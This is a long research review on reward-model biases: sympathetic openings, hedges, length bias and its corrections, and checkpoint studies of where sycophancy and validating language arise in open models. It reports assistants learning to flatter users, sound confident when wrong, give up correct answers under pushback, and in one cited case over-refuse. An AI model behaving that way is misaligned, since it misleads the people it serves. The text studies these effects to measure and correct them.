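Without openings, accuracy, measured as agreement with the Reddit votes, was 79%. Adding "I am a woman." before the less popular answer lowered accuracy by 18 points. Adding "I am a man." there lowered it by less than 4 points, although that opening had also won almost every comparison between identical answers. A test of sympathetic openings would need both measurements, because a high win rate on identical answers does not show that an opening could make a reward model prefer worse advice.

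The researchers found large deviations between openings in all seven model architectures they tried with the legal-advice data. Those models are old and small by current standards, and developers rarely train a reward model on data from a single forum. The result shows that a few irrelevant words can matter, but it does not show that sympathetic words have this effect.

### Hedges usually lose points

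In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an opening much closer to a real preamble. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", following each with the same answer to a question. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The five reward models they tested included the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test.

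A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. The reward models usually gave hedged answers lower scores, whether the answers were right or wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The average drop for individual models ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 points.

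The leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a strong preference for directness on mathematics questions. It scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of comparisons, and when both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one in 0.7%. There were exceptions, such as a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI that preferred hedged wrong answers in 63% of comparisons on one set of general-knowledge questions.

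Arena voters also penalise tentative hedging slightly, so the direction of the effect is not surprising. But a reward model that scores a confident mistake above a tentative correct answer trains an assistant to sound sure whether or not it is right. These reward models are probably not the reason assistants habitually open with "I'm not entirely sure". The test does not cover professional caveats such as "I'm not a lawyer", which state a limit without expressing doubt about the answer.

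Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty without retraining the reward models. They recorded each model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. If *h* is the activity for a new answer and *p* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activity is

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

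This subtracts the part of the activity along the hedging direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The average accuracy penalty then fell to within 4 points of zero for every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also made the reward models' preference for direct answers depend more on whether they could rank the answers correctly. On a broad set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of the correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it ranked that question's answers correctly when none were hedged. After the correction, it preferred the direct version for 65% of the questions it ranked correctly and 34% of those it got wrong. This is closer to useful hedging, which should be more common where a model is more likely to be wrong.

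The same approach failed for agreement with the user. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the answer that agreed with the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing a single direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A hedge is a fairly simple feature of the wording, but whether agreement is warranted depends on the facts. This may also help explain why the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues worked for jargon and vagueness but not for sycophancy.

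### Searching for rewarded sympathy

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers and propose why a reward model scored one higher, whereas the tests so far began with a feature that the researchers already suspected. They checked each proposal by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the proposal is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall.

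Requiring both changes partly protects against a rewriter that tidies every text it edits. Tidying would raise the score in both edits, so a false explanation might pass the first check but would tend to fail the second. Like the double rewrite, this requirement doesn't protect against length bias.

For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the recurring explanations included a preference for friendly, validating or engaged conversation, and a preference for plain answers that start with what the user asked and avoid unnecessary commentary. These preferences can both hold if one matters more for some requests than for others, but together they do not support the idea that this reward model favours a preamble for every request.

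Explanations that passed the editing checks included "contextual mirroring", or restating the user's details or emotional framing to seem thorough and empathetic without adding anything. Another was stating uncertainty precisely, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate. A numerical caveat may therefore raise a response's score where a tentative "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it, though the two studies used different reward models.

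This is the most direct evidence that a reward model gives higher scores to empathetic wording, but it is weak. The mirroring result came from a search of only 50 pairs of answers, and the researchers did not report how many points the behaviour added. Fewer than half of the explanations proposed for this reward model passed both editing tests. The preference for validating conversation also came from grouping many individual explanations, which can make a pattern look more general than the underlying cases.

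### From scores to trained assistants

A reward model's preference matters to users only if an assistant learns it. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with the same reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They trained two small language models with the original reward model and with a version whose final scoring layer they had edited to depend less on features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the language models' answers.

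Training with the original reward model raised the average sycophancy score from 0.06 to 0.08 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.2 3B. With the edited version, the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.03. Compared with the original, the edited version led to slightly higher quality for Qwen and practically the same quality for Llama. The differences in sycophancy are small and come from a single model judge. They support a link between the reward model and the assistant's flattery, but the edit could combine corrections for several features, so the experiment can't show which one was responsible. Liu and colleagues also defined sycophancy as agreeing with or deferring to the user, so an assistant could open with stock sympathy and still get a low sycophancy score.

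Correcting one feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a penalty on length produced shorter answers but made the assistant more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Similarly, if a developer stopped rewarding "your feelings are valid" but the reward model still favoured praise, training might replace that preamble with praise.

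Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction to a reward model removed a problem or moved it elsewhere, because training changes which answers the assistant writes, and the fixed set may contain few like the new ones. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two assistants, or to select among their answers, and then checking length, confidence and sycophancy together, as well as correctness.

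## Length bias in reward models and attempts to remove it

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help. Because a preamble makes an answer longer, this length bias could lead training to favour sympathetic openings even if no rater wanted them. There is good evidence that raters tend to choose longer answers and that reward models can exaggerate this tendency. However, researchers do not seem to have tested whether the bias extends to stock sympathetic openings, so this is an inference.

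The closest test is a small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which tracks a reward model's score as an answer unfolds. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" received the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". The filler lowered the score, whereas length bias would have raised it. But this was one question with a one-word answer, and the filler expressed no sympathy.

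### How a mild preference becomes a strong bias

Early evidence of length bias comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used three collections of preference pairs: general questions judged by people, technical questions ranked by upvotes, and conversations in which a language model had written deliberately better and worse replies. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. Yet when reward models trained on these pairs scored several answers to the same prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

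To find out why, the researchers tracked how confident the reward model became about each pair of answers during training. It learned little from most pairs. The pairs it became confident about mostly fit the rule that longer is better, and its confident mistakes were mostly pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Length is easier to learn than the qualities that make one explanation better than another.

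Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained for the general questions, 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions.

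They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the general questions, the resulting assistant beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as one trained with the reward model (58%). The judges were language models, which may have a length bias of their own. But length can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive too.

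Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similarly strong link between length and score in 4,000 answers rated by a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data. More recent figures are lower. In *PIKA* (2025), which used 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the correlation was 0.31. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, against the 20% expected if length made no difference. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 for another reward model. None of these correlations separates padding from useful detail.

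How length bias affects an assistant depends on the prompts used in training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the starting model averaged 668 tokens on a general test of instructions. Training with a reward model lowered that average to 400 when the prompts were mathematics problems and raised it to 729 when they were chat prompts. Answers to mathematics problems stayed close to their original length throughout. The pressure toward longer answers therefore appeared in open-ended chat, where preambles are also most common. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an assistant whose answers grew well beyond the lengths in its English reward model's training data, although a multilingual reward model made answers slightly shorter.

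### Taking length out of an evaluation

Length bias also affects the tests that developers use to compare assistants. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could easily exploit this bias. The baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

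Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the tested model and *b* the baseline. The θ terms are their general strengths, *L* is the length of each answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of the length difference. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If the length term were 0.6 and the other terms added up to 0.2, removing the length term would lower the predicted win rate from 69% to 55%.

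With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's own style control, introduced a few months later, works much the same way. But the correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later test in which one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

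A length-controlled score would also reveal little about preambles. A ten-word opening barely changes the length difference between two long answers. If the judge scores answers higher for the sympathy itself, that benefit stays in θ and looks like general quality.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested whether length could outweigh correctness. They used school mathematics questions because a correct solution can be short or long. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. They then had the model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

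The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when it was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer reward models were less likely to choose a correct solution once it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The padding may also have made the solutions less clear, which would justify a small penalty, but not one large enough to make a model prefer a wrong solution.

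Results on mathematics may not carry over to chat. Lamparth and colleagues had the same reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions. The three newer Skywork models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, while the Allen Institute's model gave slightly higher scores to shorter ones (−0.06). Correlations this weak make length a less convincing explanation for preambles in current assistants than it was in 2023.

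### Four corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

$$r' = r - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

A length penalty lowers the reward as much for a word of advice as for a word of sympathy. It can also make training difficult. When Singhal and colleagues tried a version of it, the reward failed to rise on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

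A second approach gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. *ODIN* (2024) trains both on the same human preferences, with an extra objective that pushes the length signal into one head and keeps it out of the other. The developer then discards the length head and trains the assistant with the quality head. This assumes that quality and length are unrelated. If longer answers are better for some requests, the quality head misses part of what it should measure.

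To remove length bias, Shen and colleagues train a large reward model alongside a small one, which they later discard. The small model receives scrambled input, so it can learn little except crude patterns such as length. The method treats anything simple enough for the small model to learn as bias. That might include some stock phrases, although the researchers did not test this.

The third approach first measures the shape of the bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model. They train a small network to predict an answer's score from its length alone, which produces a curve. They then retrain the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They alternate between training the two models, eight steps at a time, so that the curve continues to match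 the bias as it changes.

The score rises almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or even falls slightly. The 20 extra tokens of a preamble would therefore raise the score of a 50-token answer but do little for a 500-token one. If length bias does encourage preambles, it should do so mainly in short answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared three of these corrections on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures show how often the reward model agreed with human choices, depending on which answer was longer. The last two describe assistants trained on the reward model's choices.

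| Reward model | Agreement when people chose the longer answer | Agreement when people chose the shorter answer | Average tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| Separate length head | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve gave the most balanced reward model and the best assistant, with answers about a third shorter. The reward model's overall agreement with human preferences fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The researchers argue that a biased model can score well by choosing the longer answer, since people preferred it in 58% of pairs. But the method treats the entire average relationship between length and score as bias, including any part that reflects better content. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that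 human preferences may depend on length.

The fourth approach, probe-based removal, works inside a trained reward model. Fein and colleagues used the same method as for hedging, but removed the direction that separates padded from short versions of the same correct solutions. This assumes that padding has a separate direction from useful detail. The assumption is more plausible here than in the other methods because the padded solutions in their training examples were no more correct than the short ones.

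On RewardBench 2, removing the direction cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models that had penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, so the method can correct a penalty on padding as well as a preference for length. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five but lowered it for the Allen Institute's model.

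Lamparth and colleagues compared the probe with another published correction, which estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, this correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But an assistant learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed sign for three of the five reward models. A correction can therefore nearly remove the overall trend while leaving, or even reversing, the bias that affects training.

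### How a correction moves the problem

Even a successful length correction leaves the reward model's other preferences in place. Longer answers then raise the score less during training, so the incentive shifts toward other features that raise it. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift reward bias substitution.

They work out a simplified case in which answer features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Let *w* be the weight on length that the correction removes, and let λ again be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The correction changes the average level of another feature *j* by

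$$\Delta_j = -\frac{w}{\lambda}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, j)$$

where Cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers. It is positive if longer answers tend to have more of the feature and negative if they have less. Features that go with long answers therefore become rarer, and features that go with short answers become more common. Models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so confident answers tend to be shorter. Discouraging length should then make answers more confident, and reward models already tend to favour confidence.

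To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run. They then measured accuracy on TriviaQA, which has factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

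| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but accuracy on the factual questions fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without a penalty, these measures stayed close to those of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change. MMLU accuracy held up, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem.

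The experiment provides stronger evidence that the penalty does harm than that it does so through the proposed mechanism. The strongest penalty widened the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 19 points, but 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy, and the researchers did not measure whether the reward for confidence caused it. The runs also varied widely, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the strongest penalty. The results for the weaker penalty were mostly within the margin of error. The experiment used one small assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

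Other assistants may develop different problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which a similar penalty left three models prone to over-cautious refusals. Correcting several features together can reduce the risk. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases by adjusting selected units inside the reward model, after searching 16,807 combinations of settings. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that this approach can still move the problem to a feature that nobody measured.

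### What happens to a short flattering opener

When a correction removes the reward for length, preambles that training favours only because they add words should disappear, but those that score well for their wording may survive because they are short. "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this." has 38 characters, so a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which *Debiasing Reward Models* used, would subtract 0.038 points. In the earlier worked example, a sympathetic opening that 55% of raters preferred added about 0.2 points to the score, so an opening of this length would still add about 0.16 after the penalty.

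Suppose the same assistant could also add a 500-character explanation that 60% of raters prefer. The explanation would add about 0.4 points to the reward, but the length penalty would subtract 0.5. Training would therefore discourage the explanation and still encourage the sympathy, even though more raters valued the explanation. In general, a length penalty favours text that adds the most reward per character.

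A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. The penalty would have to exceed 0.0053 points per character to cancel the opening's bonus. The 500-character explanation would then lose 2.6 points, and it would be worth adding only if at least 93% of raters preferred it.

In the earlier example, training raised the opening's frequency from 10% of answers to about 86%. A length penalty of 0.001 points per character would reduce that only to 74%. These figures assume that the bonuses add up and that training reaches its theoretical optimum, so they show the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

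A length penalty might encourage some kinds of flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreement probably takes more explaining. With a penalty of 0.001 points per character, this difference would give the endorsing answer an advantage of 0.12 points, which would more than offset the penalty for the length of the apology.

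This link is only a correlation, and it concerns endorsement rather than opening phrases. When the same models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, the length of their full answers did not reliably correlate with that verdict. In the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the assistant gave in when a user objected, but the researchers did not count compliments or sympathetic openings. It is still unknown whether a length penalty makes these more common.

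### Length that people want

All these corrections risk removing words that readers value. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's desirability from its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. On this view, part of the preference for longer answers is a preference for more information. Someone who asks how to appeal against a parking fine may well want the deadline, the address and an example letter, and a reward model should score an answer that includes all three above a single sentence.

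Some evidence suggests that length corrections can make reward models worse at matching people's preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections, balanced training data and separate length heads. Both lowered the reward model's overall agreement with people and more than doubled its failure rate on requests where people favoured the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing the data reduced accuracy on all three datasets, but on the technical questions it produced an assistant whose answers were shorter and won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary training.

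The distinction between words and information also weakens the case that length bias produces preambles. "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" adds seven words and almost no information about the dripping tap. It would barely raise the score from a reward model that favors information, but one that favors length would reward it like any other seven words. A direct test would compare the same answer with a sympathetic opening, a neutral opening of equal length, and no opening. If both openings raised the score equally, length would be the likely cause. If the sympathetic one raised it more, the extra gain would come from its wording.

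## Training experiments on where validating language comes from and what warmth costs

Tests of a finished reward model can show which responses it scores highly, but not when an assistant learned to validate people. That requires checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in its training, and few developers publish them. The published checkpoints suggest that models learn most validating language during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. However, many fine-tuning examples were written by older assistants that had already gone through preference training, so the habit may have come from that earlier training.

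The usual explanation for validating language is training on preference ratings. Wu and colleagues summarise a study by Mrinank Sharma and others of early assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In that study, answers that matched the user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. Training for high ratings could therefore make an assistant more agreeable and less truthful.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia work out when this should happen. The direction of the change depends on whether the starting model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers. Suppose a share *p* of its answers agree with the user, and these score *g* points higher on average. A small amount of training then changes the share by about

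$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,g$$

where λ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. But the formula takes *p* as given, and a model might already agree with or validate most users when preference training starts.

### Scores at every checkpoint

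Yang and colleagues checked this in three model families whose developers have published both checkpoints and training data: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The only unpublished data is the original training text for Meta's Llama 3.1, which Tülu 3 starts from. The researchers tested each family's base model, which has only learned to continue text, its checkpoints after fine-tuning and after preference training, and its final release. The final releases of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, while SmolLM3's developers merged the preference-trained model with another checkpoint.

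Every checkpoint took three tests. SycEval has 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions, followed by challenges that promote a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented journal article as support. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the second test, by Ethan Perez and others, the model reads a description of a user, including the user's opinion, and picks one of two positions. A score of 50% would mean the model agrees and disagrees with users equally often.

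The third test, ELEPHANT, uses yes-or-no labels for validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. Its score here averages four rates: validation and indirect language in answers to advice requests, validation in answers to Reddit posters whom the community judged at fault, and acceptance of the framing in answers to statements with a built-in assumption.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
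| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
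| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

On ELEPHANT, the fine-tuned checkpoints scored about the same as the final models. Preference training changed the average by between −2.4 and +4.0 points. Where it raised a score on any of the three tests, the increase averaged 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from the last stage, which rewards checkable answers instead of preferred ones.

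On SycEval, by contrast, all three fine-tuned models gave up correct answers less often than their base models did, although an intermediate SmolLM3 checkpoint had an even lower rate, 24.5%. The same training stage therefore made models both more resistant to false claims and far more likely to reassure people than their base versions.

### Validation on its own

The average of four rates is a rough measure of preambles, because two of the rates are unrelated to reassurance. Yang and colleagues also report the validation rates separately.

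| Share of answers with validation | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice requests** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 36.9% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 47.1% | 83.9% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 43.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| **Posters judged to be at fault** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | 14.4% | 61.4% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 19.6% | 74.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
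| Tülu 3 | 18.0% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 52.6% |

The same judge, GPT-4o, found validation in 19.3% of human answers to the advice requests and 6.7% of human answers to the posters at fault. Fine-tuning raised the models' rates by 21 to 43 points on the advice requests and by 38 to 54 points on the Reddit posts. These increases are approximate because base models often repeat themselves or invent further questions. The base rates cover only the answers that a second judge rated coherent and relevant, between 15% and 48% of them. Including all answers lowers the base rates and makes the increases larger.

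Preference training lowered validation in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 by about 4 to 10 points. In OLMo 3, it raised validation by 5.6 points on the advice requests and 13.6 points on the Reddit posts, which concern people whom others thought were in the wrong. Much of the increase on the Reddit posts is not visible in the ELEPHANT average because OLMo 3's other two rates fell slightly.

The average also excludes indirect language in answers to posters who were at fault. Preference training raised the rate of such language from 65.8% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3, but lowered it slightly in SmolLM3. Preference training may therefore contribute more to hedged advice than to sympathy.

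### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues needed a measure they could apply to thousands of training examples. For 450 items from the opinion test, they recorded each model's internal activity when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. They used the average difference as a direction for sycophancy, similar to the direction for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

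They checked it by adding the direction to the models' activity while the models answered 20 new prompts, such as a request to approve a bad wedding toast. A model judge scored the answers for sycophancy out of 100. With the direction added, the score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for OLMo 3, from 27.2 to 28.0.

The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. On average, fine-tuning data scored higher than preference data for Tülu 3, lower for OLMo 3, and the same for SmolLM3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, counting repeats, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family all came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that models may get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

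The contents of the datasets give reason to doubt this. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematical word problems. In a typical one, a farmer called Mr Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. The answer explains which averages to compare and contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring data often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly style. Answers of only one or two tokens also received extreme scores. Because the direction comes from agreement with opinions, it may fail to capture sympathy at all.

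Comparing the number of examples is also misleading, because in preference training a model learns from the contrast between two answers. The chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data push models that way. A small but consistent contrast across 200,000 pairs could matter more than millions of examples with no particular slant. Yang and colleagues call the scores suggestive and do not claim that they establish a cause.

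### Could preferences still be responsible?

Much of the fine-tuning data comes from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. If that training led those models to validate users, their example answers could pass on the behavior, and it would look like a product of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say they cannot trace it because the developers of those models do not publish their training recipes.

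As a first check, they scored 1,000 pairs of human replies from Reddit, where votes show which reply users preferred. The preferred reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in only 52% to 53% of pairs. This suggests a very weak preference for sycophancy, but votes on human replies may differ from the choices of people paid to rate assistants.

The preference data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) raise another problem, which the paper does not list among its limitations. Its description of OLMo 3's training shows that the model's preference pairs did not come from human raters. For about half, the developers had a strong model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen answer and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Tülu 3's pairs also came from a GPT judge,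 and SmolLM3's derive from Tülu 3's. The checkpoints therefore show the effects of training on mostly artificial preferences and provide little evidence about training on human ones.

Blank and colleagues also found a much larger effect at this stage. They asked OLMo 3 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model changed 12% of its correct answers to wrong ones after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval. SycEval may be less sensitive to changes in how models handle mild doubt, because its challenges name a specific wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues found that models give in to such challenges more often. Both teams found a decrease for Tülu 3.

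To identify the cause in OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues swapped the preference labels on pairs of answers by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were preferred and 0.6% of the time when Qwen3-0.6B's were. Qwen3-32B itself gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and training passed this difference on to the model.

Yet the answers showed almost no recognisable signs of giving in to the user. A model judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports that filtering out 30,000 pairs reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy only slightly.

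An assistant might learn validating language in the same way, because the model that wrote the preferred answers was generally more reassuring, even if no rater chose an answer for its sympathy. That would fit the rise in OLMo 3's validation rate during preference training, but Blank and colleagues did not measure validation.

A high starting rate can also hide an effect, a possibility Yang and colleagues do not discuss. The formula for the effect of a reward gap includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of the answers show a behaviour and about 0.14 when 84% do, so the same reward gap has only about half the effect at the higher rate. OLMo 3's rise of 5.6 points on the advice requests would correspond to at least 10 points from a starting rate of 50%. But a high starting rate can't explain why validation fell in Tülu 3, which started at 55.6% or 64.9% and had plenty of room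 to rise.

Yang and colleagues say that their models are small and may not represent larger ones. A broader study offers some reassurance about the number of model families, though not about their size. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development, including models of up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a moral question, such as whether it was acceptable to put peanuts in a severely allergic friend's cookies, along with a first verdict written as if it were the model's own. A simulated user then disagreed or made a neutral remark.

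In most of these model lines, the tendency to give in was already present before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply when the later part of its initial training introduced instructions and answers. Before that, disagreement raised the chance that the model abandoned the verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 more training steps, the gap was 59 points. In Apertus, the increase came with fine-tuning. Later training raised the average in some models and lowered it in others.

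But the questions on which a model gave in most changed a lot. For Tülu 3, these questions were much easier to predict from its own preference-trained checkpoint than from another model trained from the same base. So preference training can change which users a model gives in to even when the average hardly changes. Huang and Cai measured changes in a model's verdict, and nobody seems to have done the same for validation.

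### Training models to sound warmer

Consecutive checkpoints differ in data, training method and much else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran a more controlled experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They used supervised fine-tuning alone to make five existing assistants warmer (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o), then measured how often the assistants gave wrong answers.

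The training data came from 1,617 conversations that users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 chatbot answers. The researchers balanced factual, creative, technical and advice requests, as well as refusals, so that the models would not specialise in one kind of task. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound warmer without changing its content. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write informally, as if to a trusted friend. The researchers also told it to keep additions short, avoid emojis and greet only users who had greeted it.

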